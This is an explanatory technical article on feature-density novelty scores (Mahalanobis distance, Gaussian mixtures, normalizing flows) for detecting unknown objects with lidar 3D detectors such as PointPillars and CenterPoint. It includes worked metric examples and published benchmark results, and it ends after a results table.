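# Feature-density novelty scores for unknown objects in lidar 3D object detectors

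## What does a lidar object detector compute, and what is an unknown object to it?

A lidar 3D object detector is a neural network that takes a laser scan of the surroundings, usually from a sensor on a car, and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, size, heading and class label, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The developers fix the set of labels before training, so an object of any other class gets either no box or the wrong label.

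The wrong label often comes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) shows examples in which the detector PointPillars labelled a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. Driving software that acts on such a box may brake hard for a bike rack. Most systems use some form of filtering to discard low-confidence boxes, but this does not remove a box with a confidence of 0.86.

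A novelty score is a number for each detection that should be higher for unknown objects than for known ones. Feature-density methods compute it by fitting a probability model to the detector's internal feature vectors for known training objects. A detection gets a higher score when its feature vector has a lower density under this model. It is unclear whether this works on lidar, because laser data differ from photographs in ways that affect the features. In their review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) criticize most work on outdoor lidar for applying existing methods and overlooking the sparsity and occlusion of the scans.

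### From laser points to boxes

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and records where they reflect. One scan is a list of *N* points, each with coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* and the intensity of the returned light. The points have no natural order, and most of the space around the car contains none. *N* depends on the sensor. Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, report about 30,000 points per scan for the 32-beam lidar used in the nuScenes driving dataset and about 180,000 for the 64-beam lidar used in the Waymo dataset. Each object accounts for a small share of the points, and that share shrinks with distance.

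Convolutional networks need a regular grid, so a detector of this type must first convert the list of points into one. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground plane into squares 0.16 m on a side and groups the points above each square into a vertical column called a pillar. For detecting cars, the grid extends 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, giving 220,000 squares, about 97% of which are empty.

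Each point then gets five extra numbers, three for its offset from the mean position of the points in its pillar and two for its offset from the pillar's centre. A small network (one linear layer, a normalisation step, and a step that sets negative values to zero) turns each point's nine numbers into 64. For each of the 64, the detector takes the largest value among the pillar's points. The pillar therefore becomes a vector of length 64, whether it contains one point or eighty.

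The network puts these vectors back at their places on the ground plane and fills the empty squares with zeros. This gives a bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map, a grid seen from above in which each cell holds a vector. Ordinary 2D convolutions can process this map like an image with 64 channels instead of three. PointPillars runs it through three blocks of convolutions, each coarser than the one before, with 64, 128 and 256 channels. It then brings the three outputs to a common resolution with 128 channels each and stacks them, so each cell of the final map holds 384 numbers. Because of the convolutions, those numbers depend on a patch of ground much wider than the cell.

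The detector makes its boxes from templates called anchor boxes. The anchor for cars is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the detector places it at each cell in two orientations. It uses the cell's vector to compute a class score for each anchor, plus corrections that shift, resize and rotate the anchor to fit the object. Where several boxes overlap, it keeps the one with the highest score.

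In training, each anchor counts as positive or negative depending on how well it fits an annotated object. Lang and colleagues treat a car anchor as positive if its overlap with an annotated car (intersection over union, seen from above) exceeds 0.6, or if no other anchor fits that car better. They treat it as negative if the overlap is below 0.45 and leave the anchors in between out of the loss. An anchor over a wall, a hedge or a bike rack has no annotated car under it, so it becomes a negative example. The detector therefore gets a great deal of training on these things without ever getting labels saying what they are.

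CenterPoint (Yin and colleagues) does not use anchors. Its encoder can divide space into the same pillars or into voxels, small blocks that measure 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.2 m on nuScenes. The voxel version applies 3D convolutions and then flattens the height dimension, which again yields a BEV feature map. More 2D layers follow, and the last layers that all outputs share form the neck. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024) uses a CenterPoint model whose neck feature map has 512 channels.

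CenterPoint computes one heatmap per class from that map, with a value between 0 and 1 in each cell. A cell whose value exceeds those of its eight neighbours counts as the centre of an object. The detector reads the object's size, height, heading and velocity from the same cell in other output maps. During training, the target heatmap has a small Gaussian bump around each annotated centre and zeros elsewhere. Yin and colleagues note that this makes most locations background, so they widened the bumps to get more positive signal from each object.

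In this first pass, CenterPoint computes everything about an object from the vector at its centre. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this vector may hold too little information, because the laser often reaches only the side of a car and not its middle. They add an optional second stage that refines the result using four more vectors, one from each vertical face of the box.

A novelty score can take its input from several arrays inside the detector. In PointPillars, these are the outputs of the three convolution blocks and the stacked map that follows them, which Huang and colleagues call the backbone feature map. In CenterPoint, they are the layers of the voxel encoder (after a sum over height), the 2D layers and the neck. The backbone feature map and the neck feed their detectors' final outputs. A detection corresponds to a place in each map, and the vector at that place is the object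 feature vector. Both detectors also produce logits, the raw class outputs before the function that maps them to the range from 0 to 1. Each detection has only a few logits, and they already reflect the detector's decision about the label.

### What counts as unknown

An input is unknown to an image classifier if it belongs to none of the classes. If the classes are the ten handwritten digits, any picture without a digit is unknown. Huang and colleagues point out that this definition fails for detectors. A detector learns foreground classes, which it should find, and a background class, which it should ignore and which covers everything else. Every object therefore belongs to some class, so nothing would be unknown, and the bike rack would be background that the detector misclassified.

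Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining "unknown" relative only to the part of the foreground that the training set shows. For instance, a dataset recorded entirely in Europe will lack car models that aren't sold there, even though they are still cars. They then sort objects into eight kinds, according to whether each object is foreground or background, whether the training set represents it, and whether the detector puts a box on it.

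| Kind | Class | Represented in training? | Box? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreground | Yes | Yes | An ordinary parked car, detected as a car |
| 2 | Foreground | Yes | No | An ordinary pedestrian whom the detector misses |
| 3 | Foreground | No | Yes | A cyclist with a dog on his back, detected as a cyclist |
| 4 | Foreground | No | No | A person in a costume whom the detector misses |
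| 5 | Background | Yes | Yes | A common traffic cone, detected as a pedestrian |
| 6 | Background | Yes | No | A common bush without a box |
| 7 | Background | No | Yes | An uncommon bike rack, detected as a person |
| 8 | Background | No | No | An odd street sculpture without a box |

The examples for kinds 3 to 7 come from Huang and colleagues, and the rest are ordinary illustrations. The parked car and the missed pedestrian are known objects, while the other six lie outside the foreground in the training set.

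A novelty score can be computed only for a box that the detector has produced. It can therefore help with the cyclist with the dog, the traffic cone and the bike rack (kinds 3, 5 and 7), but not with the person in the costume, who has no box. In *HD-OOD3D*, Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) ran CenterPoint on the driving dataset Argoverse 2 and found a usable box near only about a quarter of the annotated unknown objects, compared with half of the known ones.

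The three kinds that a score can address also differ in how useful a warning is. The cyclist with the dog already has the right label, so a high novelty score casts doubt on a correct answer. The training scans contained plenty of traffic cones, all as negative examples, so the detector made an error on a familiar object. Only the bike rack is both unfamiliar and mislabelled. A density model fitted to known objects cannot separate these cases, because it includes no background vectors. It measures how unusual a vector is for a car or a pedestrian, whatever the reason.

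Kösel and colleagues define unknown objects differently. They want to find objects that a detector should report but has no class for, and they use the rare annotated classes of nuScenes, such as strollers, animals, debris and bicycle racks. They also removed every scan containing such an object from the detector's training data, about 35% of it, because a detector trained on scans with unlabelled strollers learns to treat strollers as background. A stroller that still gets a box from such a detector is a case like the traffic cone, but with those scans removed it is a case like the bike rack.

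Papers define unknown objects differently. Huang and colleagues treat a signboard that the detector labels as a pedestrian as a standard example of an unknown object. Kösel and colleagues discuss a scene with the same mistake, but signboards are on neither their known nor their unknown list, so they count the box as an ordinary false detection and exclude it from their scores. Soum-Fontez and colleagues define the 11 rarest classes of Argoverse 2 as unknown, which makes a school bus unknown even though a bus is known.

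Li and colleagues define unknown objects more broadly still. They include unseen classes, such as a kangaroo, as well as unusual members of known classes, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar, and changes in appearance from weather or lighting. The vehicle with the bullbar, like the cyclist with his dog, is an unusual foreground object, and Huang and colleagues left tests on such objects to future work.

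### How to grade a score

A detector could also handle unknown objects by adding "unknown" to its list of labels, as open-set detectors do. Soum-Fontez and colleagues prefer a score because open-set detectors lose accuracy on the known classes, and because a box with a score keeps its original label, which later parts of the driving system may need. Using a score requires choosing a threshold above which an object counts as unknown, though the usual metrics don't depend on a single threshold.

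To determine which detections are of known objects and which are of unknown ones, Kösel and colleagues match each detected box to an annotated object whose centre lies within 0.5 m of it, seen from above. They discard boxes that have no match.

Suppose this leaves seven detections. The five known objects have novelty scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and the two unknown objects have scores of 0.60 and 0.90.

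**AUROC** is the probability that a random unknown object gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. Five known and two unknown objects make ten pairs of one known and one unknown object. The unknown object at 0.90 scores higher than all five known ones. The one at 0.60 scores higher than four of them but lower than the known object at 0.70. The unknown object scores higher in nine of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 90%. Random scores would give 50%.

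**FPR-95** is the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known objects, so lower is better. With only five known objects, accepting 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must lie just above 0.70. This threshold accepts the unknown object at 0.60 and rejects the one at 0.90, which makes the FPR-95 50%. One odd known object raised the threshold enough to accept an unknown one, and in larger samples too the FPR-95 depends heavily on the known objects with the highest scores. A novelty score can have a good AUROC and still have a bad FPR-95.

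**AUPR-E** is the area under the precision-recall curve with unknown objects as the positive class. At each point in the list, ranked from highest to lowest novelty score, recall is the share of all unknown objects found so far, and precision is the share of objects passed so far that are unknown. The first object, at 0.90, is unknown, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. The second, at 0.70, is known. The third, at 0.60, is unknown, so recall reaches 1 and precision is 2/3. Averaging the precision at each unknown object, a common way to compute the area, gives (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%. Random scores would give roughly the share of unknown objects in the sample, here 2/7 or 29%. Some papers also report AUPR-S, which takes known objects as the positive class. It is 97% in this example and usually close to 100% on real datasets, where most objects are known.

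Of the three main metrics, only AUPR-E depends on how rare unknown objects are. Replacing each known object in the example with ten copies leaves the AUROC at 90% and the FPR-95 at 50%. But ten known objects at 0.70 now come before the unknown one at 0.60, so precision at that object falls to 2/12 and AUPR-E drops from 83% to 58%.

Real data are far more imbalanced than that. The nuScenes validation set of Kösel and colleagues has 4,513 unknown objects and roughly 200,000 known ones, and that of Soum-Fontez and colleagues has 28,271 and 1,391,546. In both, about 2% of the annotated objects are unknown. If the detector found known and unknown objects equally often, random scores would give an AUPR-E of about 2%. An AUPR-E of 20% would then be ten times the chance level, even though it looks poor beside an AUROC of 90%.

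## How is a novelty score computed from the detector's features?

Computing a feature-density score doesn't require retraining the detector. The developer chooses a layer, extracts the feature vectors of known training objects from it, and fits a probability model to them. When the detector later produces a box, the developer extracts a vector for that box in the same way and uses the fitted model to compute its score. Finally, the developer sets a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects. Methods differ mainly in where on the feature map they read the vector and in which model they fit.

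### Choosing a layer

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers, argues against computing a novelty score from the logits. It does so because training fits the class outputs closely to the labels, and an abnormal input can get a confident output if it lies far from the decision boundary. Logits are still the easiest values to use, since the detector already outputs them.

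The detector's internal feature vector holds more information than its class scores. In PointPillars, each class score is a weighted sum of the 384 numbers in a cell of the backbone feature map. The bike rack that scored 0.86 as a pedestrian must be similar to pedestrians in a few of these sums, but its vector can still differ from theirs in several hundred other directions. A density model fitted to pedestrian feature vectors may detect that difference.

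Huang and colleagues tried four maps in PointPillars: the backbone feature map and the outputs of the three convolution blocks, conv2x, conv4x and conv8x. Some of these maps are coarser than the one that carries the anchors, so Huang and colleagues copied each coarse vector to all the finer cells it covers. If conv8x is eight times coarser than the pillar grid, as its name suggests, each of its vectors covers an area of 1.28 m by 1.28 m, so two pedestrians standing close together can have the same vector.

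In image classifiers, Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separate unknown inputs from known ones better than the last layer does. They therefore combined the scores of all layers in a weighted sum, choosing the weights by logistic regression on validation samples. The basic form of this method needs examples of unknown inputs, which a developer may not have.

On lidar, later layers seem to work better. Kösel and colleagues trained a small classifier on vectors from different parts of CenterPoint, and its FPR-95 fell from 56% with the 3D encoder layers to 37% with the neck. They attribute the improvement to the semantic information gathered in later layers. This is only indirect evidence for density scores, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore directions that don't help, while a density model treats an unusual value in any direction as a sign of novelty.

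### Reading a vector for each object

An image classifier produces one feature vector per image, but a lidar scan contains many objects. Pooling the scan's whole feature map would mix the objects' features with each other and with those of their surroundings, so Huang and colleagues use the feature vectors at individual cells of the map.

The training vectors come from the cells of all positive anchors. If a car has exactly the anchor's size and heading and is centred on a cell, an anchor shifted by up to 0.97 m lengthwise or 0.40 m sideways still exceeds the required overlap of 0.6. On a map with cells 0.32 m wide, twice the width of a pillar, this gives nine positive anchors. A car that fits no anchor well may have only one.

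Huang and colleagues treat these vectors as independent training samples instead of averaging them. A car that matches the template can therefore count nine times as much in the fitted model as one that doesn't. The nine vectors also depend on largely the same patch of ground, so the fit has fewer independent examples than vectors. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) makes the same simplification for images, treating neighbouring pixels as independent samples.

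At test time, the novelty score is computed from the feature vector at the cell of the anchor that produced the final box. Only the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes is kept, so this choice favours the cell where the detector gave the object its highest score as a known class.

CenterPoint has no anchors, so Kösel and colleagues read the 512-channel neck map at the centre of the box. The centre rarely coincides with the centre of a cell, and they use bilinear interpolation between the four nearest cells:

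$$v = (1-a)(1-b)\,F_{00} + a(1-b)\,F_{10} + (1-a)b\,F_{01} + ab\,F_{11}$$

The four $F$ are the vectors of these cells, and $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, give the box centre's position between the cells along the two ground directions. With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.5$, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. Each object has one vector, whatever its size, and the vector changes smoothly as the box moves.

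Kösel and colleagues trained their classifier on vectors taken at the centres of annotated boxes and tested it on vectors taken at the centres of predicted boxes. They had to use annotated boxes for training because CenterPoint misses many of the artificial objects in their training data. A density model that follows the same procedure is fitted to vectors from exact box centres, then scores vectors from slightly displaced centres, off by up to 0.5 m for boxes that count in their evaluation. This displacement alone could make a known object look slightly unusual.

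*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) still uses the centre readout. It passes the neck map of a frozen CenterPoint through two small trained convolution layers before applying the readout. It then mixes the result, at a weight of 0.9, with a scene vector that holds each channel's largest value across the map. It also appends 64 numbers computed from the box's position, size and heading.

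### The Mahalanobis distance

Let $v$ be an object feature vector with $k$ entries, so $k$ is 384 for the PointPillars backbone map and 512 for the CenterPoint neck. Lee and colleagues compute the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} v_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(v_i-\mu_c)(v_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th training vector and $y_i$ its class. $N_c$ is the number of training vectors in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each entry around its class mean, and the other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c^2$ to each class and the novelty score $M$ are then

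$$d_c^2(v) = (v-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c), \qquad M(v) = \min_c d_c^2(v)$$

With one feature, the squared distance is $(v-\mu_c)^2/\sigma^2$, the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many features, the inverse covariance matrix applies this scaling in every direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where known objects vary little. Lee and colleagues use the negative of $M$ as a confidence score, so ranking detections from lowest to highest confidence is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest $M$.

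Sharing one covariance matrix across classes helps when some classes have few training examples. With 384 features, the matrix has 73,920 distinct entries, and a class with fewer than 385 training vectors has a covariance matrix without an inverse. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples per class as the reason for sharing. The drawback is that all classes are then modeled with the same shape and spread in feature space.

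Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian classes. If each class is Gaussian and all share $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. The log probability of class $c$ is $w_c^{\top}v + b_c$ plus a term that is equal for all classes, where

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

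and $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ among known objects. They conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian.

The features might be Gaussian, but other feature distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. The derivation also drops the term $-\frac{1}{2}v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$ because it is equal for all classes. A classifier can therefore be accurate even if the Gaussian model gets this term badly wrong, but a novelty score depends heavily on it, because its magnitude grows without limit as $v$ moves away from every class. The argument for Gaussian features is even weaker for a detector, because its class outputs must also separate objects from a background that has no single cluster.

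Lee and colleagues checked the model by assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, which gave about the same accuracy as the softmax classifier. This is evidence that the class means are well placed, but it doesn't test how well the model describes regions far from them.

### Gaussian density and the mixture

A Gaussian also gives a probability density. If class $c$ has its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, the log density of $v$ is

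$$\log p(v \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_c^2(v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma_c - \tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where $d_c^2$ now uses $\Sigma_c$. The determinant $\det\Sigma_c$ measures how large a volume the class occupies in feature space. A class that spreads over a larger volume has a lower density everywhere near its centre, because the total probability must be 1. The last term is the same for all classes.

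If all classes share one covariance matrix, the determinant term is the same for all of them, so the class with the smallest distance always has the highest density. With separate matrices, a different class can have the highest density.

In an example with two features and two classes, class A has mean (0, 0) and the identity matrix $I$ as its covariance, so its standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Class B has mean (5, 3) and covariance $9I$, so its standard deviation is 3 in every direction. A detection has the feature vector (2, 0).

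The squared distance to A is 2² + 0² = 4. The difference from B's mean is (−3, −3), so the squared distance to B is (9 + 9)/9 = 2, and B is nearer. The covariance determinants are 1 for A and 81 for B, and half their logarithms are 0 and about 2.2. Without the common constant, the log density is −4/2 = −2 under A and −2/2 − 2.2 = −3.2 under B. The detection fits A better, with a density about 3.3 times as high as under B.

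The choice of class matters less for a novelty score than the ranking of detections. That changes as well, as a second detection at exactly the mean of B shows:

| Detection | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Log density under A | Log density under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | −2 | −3.2 |
| (5, 3) | 34 | 0 | −17 | −2.2 |

By Mahalanobis distance, the detection at (5, 3) scores 0, the lowest possible novelty, and the first detection scores 2. By density, (5, 3) is more novel than the first detection, because its highest log density is −2.2 compared with −2. This can happen because a typical member of a class with widely spread features can have a lower density than an unusual member of a class with tightly clustered features.

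Lee and colleagues' version avoids the disagreement over which class to choose. If A and B have equally many training vectors, the shared covariance is the average, $5I$. The squared distance from (2, 0) is then 0.8 to A and 3.6 to B, so A is nearer. But with the shared covariance, members of A all look ordinary, and members of B look unusual too often.

Most density methods combine the classes into a Gaussian mixture:

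$$q(v) = \sum_c \pi_c\, p(v \mid c)$$

The novelty score is $-\log q(v)$. With equal shares for A and B, the first detection has a log density of −2.4 and the second −2.9, again without the constant.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses this model for image classifiers, with one Gaussian per class, each with its own mean and covariance. Because the training points are already labeled by class, the means and covariances can be computed in one pass over the data. Fitting a general mixture requires an iterative algorithm to decide which point belongs to which component. *OCCUQ* (2025) follows the same procedure in a related 3D task, predicting which small blocks of space are occupied, and fits the mixture to the blocks' feature vectors.

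The shares $\pi_c$ penalise rare classes when they are set to the class frequencies, as Shojaei Miandashti, Zou and Mehltretter (2024) do in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* for a network that labels single lidar points. On the nuScenes validation set, 39% of known objects are cars and 1.2% are bicycles. These frequencies would lower the log density of a bicycle by 3.5 relative to that of a car, the same effect as adding 7 units of squared distance. A rare known class would then look slightly like an unknown one. Equal shares would avoid this, but the result would no longer be the density of objects as they occur on the road.

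### Normalizing flows and the one-class SVM

A normalizing flow drops the assumption that each class is Gaussian. It is an invertible neural network $g$ that maps each feature vector $v$ to a vector $u = g(v)$ of the same length, trained so that the $u$ of known objects follow a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of $v$:

$$\log p(v) = \log p_U(g(v)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(v)}{\partial v^{\top}}\right|$$

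Here $p_U$ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The matrix $\partial g(v)/\partial v^{\top}$ is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Its determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around $v$. Where the map shrinks the space, the density at $v$ is lower than the Gaussian density at $g(v)$.

A Gaussian is the special case of a flow in which $g$ only shifts, rotates and scales the space, whereas flows in general can also bend it. For class B, the map $g(v) = (v - \mu_B)/3$ turns the class's Gaussian into a standard one and sends the detection (2, 0) to (−1, −1), where the log density is −1 without the constant. The map shrinks areas by a factor of 9, which adds −log 9, about −2.2. The sum is −3.2, as before.

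For a general network with hundreds of inputs, the determinant would be expensive to compute. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, solved this with layers that change only part of the vector at a time. Such a coupling layer copies the first $m$ entries and rescales and shifts the rest:

$$u_{1:m} = v_{1:m}, \qquad u_{m+1:k} = v_{m+1:k}\odot\exp\big(s(v_{1:m})\big) + t(v_{1:m})$$

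The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $s$ and $t$ are neural networks that take the first part as input. Since the first part passes through unchanged, we can recompute $s$ and $t$ from $u$ and undo the step. The Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the outputs of $s$. Neither the inverse nor the determinant requires inverting $s$ or $t$, so these networks can be as complicated as the designer likes. The next layer changes the part that this one copied.

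In the two-class example, such a layer could leave the second feature unchanged where the first is near 0 (around class A) and shrink it by a factor of 3 where the first is near 5 (around class B). A single Gaussian can't do this. Separate clusters are still hard to model with a flow, because a continuous invertible map can't split one Gaussian into several pieces, so some density remains in the gaps between the classes.

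Dinh and colleagues train the network by maximising the average log density of the training data. Huang and colleagues do this with PointPillars vectors for 2,320 steps with a batch size of 8, or five passes over the 3,712 training scans in their split of the driving dataset KITTI. For CenterPoint, Kösel and colleagues use a flow with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,024. The novelty score is again the negative log density. It has no separate class terms, so a vector that combines traits of a pedestrian and a cyclist gets whatever density the flow assigns to the region between those classes.

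Huang and colleagues also test a one-class support vector machine (SVM). It maps the training vectors into a high-dimensional space and finds the boundary that separates them from the origin with the widest margin. They train one SVM for each known class and use the highest signed distance to a boundary as the score, without estimating a density.

### Setting the threshold

Kösel and colleagues choose the threshold so that a high proportion of known objects pass, for example 95%, and ALOOD uses the same rule. The threshold is then the value below which 95% of the scores from a set of known objects lie. Setting it this way requires no unknown objects, but gives no estimate of how many unknown objects will also pass.

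The developer should compute the scores on known objects left out of the fit. The squared distance to the class mean under a shared covariance averages exactly $k$, the dimension of the vectors, over the training set, regardless of how the data are distributed. New vectors from the same distribution lie farther away on average, because the fitted covariance also reflects random variation in the training sample.

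This effect can be large. For one Gaussian class with 384 features and 1,000 independent training vectors, the average squared distance is 384 for the training vectors and about 626 for new ones. A threshold set on the training vectors would reject nearly every new object of that class. With 20,000 vectors the gap shrinks to about 2%, which is another reason to share a covariance matrix across classes when some are rare. The detector has also trained on the objects behind the training vectors, so their features may be more regular than those of cars it has never seen.

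Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues instead derive the threshold from the chi-squared distribution. If a class is Gaussian, the squared distances of its members follow this distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. They accept a lidar point as known if its squared distance is at most the 97.5% quantile, which is about 49.5 for their 32 features. In the two-class example, the 95% quantile is 6.0, so the detection at (2, 0) would be accepted for either class.

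This saves the developer from setting data aside, but every departure from the Gaussian model now changes the error rate. Their method rejected 3.4% of the known points, whereas it would have rejected at most 2.5% if the classes were exactly Gaussian. The excess is small, but the method used only 32 features and a very large number of points. With 384 features, the 95% quantile is about 431, and almost all new vectors from a class fitted to 1,000 vectors would exceed it.

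A threshold set from sorted scores accepts 95% of known objects overall, but not necessarily 95% of each class. With the shared covariance $5I$ in the example, almost all rejected known objects would come from B. In a driving dataset where cars are the largest class, the threshold could reject far more than 5% of the cyclists while still rejecting only 5% of known objects overall. Separate thresholds for each predicted class would prevent this.

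### Assumptions behind the score

The Mahalanobis and mixture scores assume that each class's features are roughly Gaussian. Many convolution layers end by setting negative values to zero, which produces many exact zeros that a Gaussian can't reproduce. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) show that features in image classifiers also depart from the Gaussian assumption because the lengths of the feature vectors vary strongly. They link this variation to the uneven performance of Mahalanobis scores across models, and show that dividing each vector by its length consistently improves the scores across 44 models.

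It isn't clear that normalising the feature vectors would also help on lidar, because a vector's length may carry information about novelty. In ALOOD, Kösel and colleagues compare a trained projection of the object features with text descriptions of the known classes. The similarity alone separated known from unknown objects poorly, so they multiply it by the length of the projected vector.

All these scores also represent a whole object with one vector. The convolutions help because they make each vector depend on a wide patch of ground, but that patch may also contain other things. A pedestrian beside an unusual object can therefore have an unusual vector. A bus may extend beyond the ground that its centre vector describes well.

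Soum-Fontez and colleagues tested different readouts on CenterPoint, using a classifier trained with labelled unknown objects. Interpolating at the box centre instead of taking the nearest cell raised the AUROC only from 85.2% to 85.4%. Replacing each cell with the maximum over its 3 × 3 neighbourhood before the readout, which they say covers a radius of 2.1 m, raised it to 88.7% and lowered the FPR-95 from 52.6% to 44.5%. The exact reading point seems to matter much less than the size of the area around it that contributes. With a density model, however, a wider neighbourhood would also include more of whatever stands next to the object.

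A low density can reveal an unknown object only if the detector keeps that object apart from known ones in feature space. Mukhoti and colleagues discuss the failure of this condition under the name feature collapse: the network maps unfamiliar inputs into regions that known inputs occupy. No density model, however accurate, can then separate them. As a remedy, they constrain the network $f$ during training so that, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

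$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d_I$ and $d_F$ are distances between inputs and between features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from ending up in the same place, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps.

They encourage this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. In their test with handwritten digits as known inputs and pictures of clothing as unknown ones, the densities of the two groups overlapped in networks without these techniques and separated in a network with them. Kösel and colleagues trained their CenterPoint with the default settings, which don't impose such a constraint.

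Finally, the training vectors must cover the conditions the vehicle will meet on the road. A density model describes known objects as they appeared in the training scans, with a particular sensor, weather and set of obstructions. If a car appears under conditions missing from those scans, its vector can fall in a low-density region, as a kangaroo's can. One possible correction is to condition the model on the object's range.

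## How well did these scores work on PointPillars?

In 2022, Huang and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first test of novelty scores on a lidar 3D object detector. They pasted unknown objects into KITTI scans, ran PointPillars on the modified scans and compared seven scores. The best density score, a normalizing flow, performed about as well as the detector's plain softmax confidence on AUROC and clearly better on FPR-95. However, the ranking changed greatly with the source of the unknown objects, and other researchers dispute whether pasted objects are a fair test.

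### Building the test set

KITTI has 7,481 annotated scans. Huang and colleagues used 3,712 of them to train the detector and fit the feature-based scores, and kept 3,769 for validation. The detector had three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist.

They then needed unknown objects that the detector would put a box on. Others had tested image detectors by holding out some of the labelled classes, but lidar datasets label only a handful of classes, and a detector may simply miss the held-out objects. So they collected the lidar points of single objects from four sources:

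- synthetic objects from the driving simulator CARLA
- KITTI's "ignored" objects, presumably annotated objects outside the three classes, such as vans and trams
- background objects in KITTI that the detector had labelled as pedestrians, which they sorted by hand into potted plants, bike racks, low traffic signs, sidewalk signs and thin signs
- unusual vehicles from the Waymo dataset, namely motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators

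Each test scan was a randomly chosen KITTI scan with the points of a randomly chosen object added. The object kept its original distance from the sensor but was placed in a random direction. Keeping the distance matters because laser beams spread out, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. An object recorded at 10 m and pasted at 40 m would have about 16 times as many points as the same object recorded at 40 m.

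A pasted object entered the test set only if it did not overlap an existing object, the detector gave it a box with a confidence above 0.3, and adding it did not change the detector's output for the other objects in the scan. The confidence condition ties the test set to one detector, though Huang and colleagues observed that several models consistently made the same mistakes on these objects. The third condition probably removed many crowded scenes, where an unknown object stands right next to a known one and their features mix.

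### Overall results

Three of the seven scores come from Monte Carlo dropout, a way of estimating a network's uncertainty. The detector processes the same scan several times, each time with a random part of its features switched off, and the class probabilities vary from pass to pass. If $p_t$ is the vector of class probabilities in pass $t$ of $T$, $\bar p$ is their average, and $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ is the entropy, then

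$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I$$

The left side is the predictive entropy, the sum on the right is the aleatoric entropy, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the predictions differ between passes. Suppose two passes give a box probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for pedestrian and background. The predictive entropy is 0.69, the aleatoric entropy is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.37. If both passes give (0.5, 0.5), the predictive entropy is again 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric, and the mutual information is zero because the predictions are the same.

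Huang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, including the pasting and training, three times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over these repetitions, in percent, for all unknown objects together.

| Score | Computed from | AUROC | FPR-95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | Backbone feature map | 90.28 ± 0.5 | 26.72 ± 1.9 |
| Maximum softmax | Class outputs | 89.95 ± 0.2 | 33.83 ± 1.3 |
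| Mahalanobis distance | Backbone feature map | 83.77 ± 0.9 | 51.01 ± 1.0 |
| Predictive entropy | Class outputs, several passes | 83.49 ± 1.3 | 39.60 ± 3.0 |
| Aleatoric entropy | Class outputs, several passes | 83.09 ± 1.4 | 41.77 ± 3.6 |
| One-class SVM | conv8x | 65.44 ± 3.0 | 66.20 ± 5.0 |
| Mutual information | Class outputs, several passes | 60.48 ± 0.8 | 97.07 ± 0.7 |

The flow's AUROC is 0.33 points higher than maximum softmax's, which is less than its own standard deviation. Its FPR-95 is about 7 points lower. About 27 of 100 unknown objects would pass as known with the flow, 34 with maximum softmax and 51 with the Mahalanobis distance.

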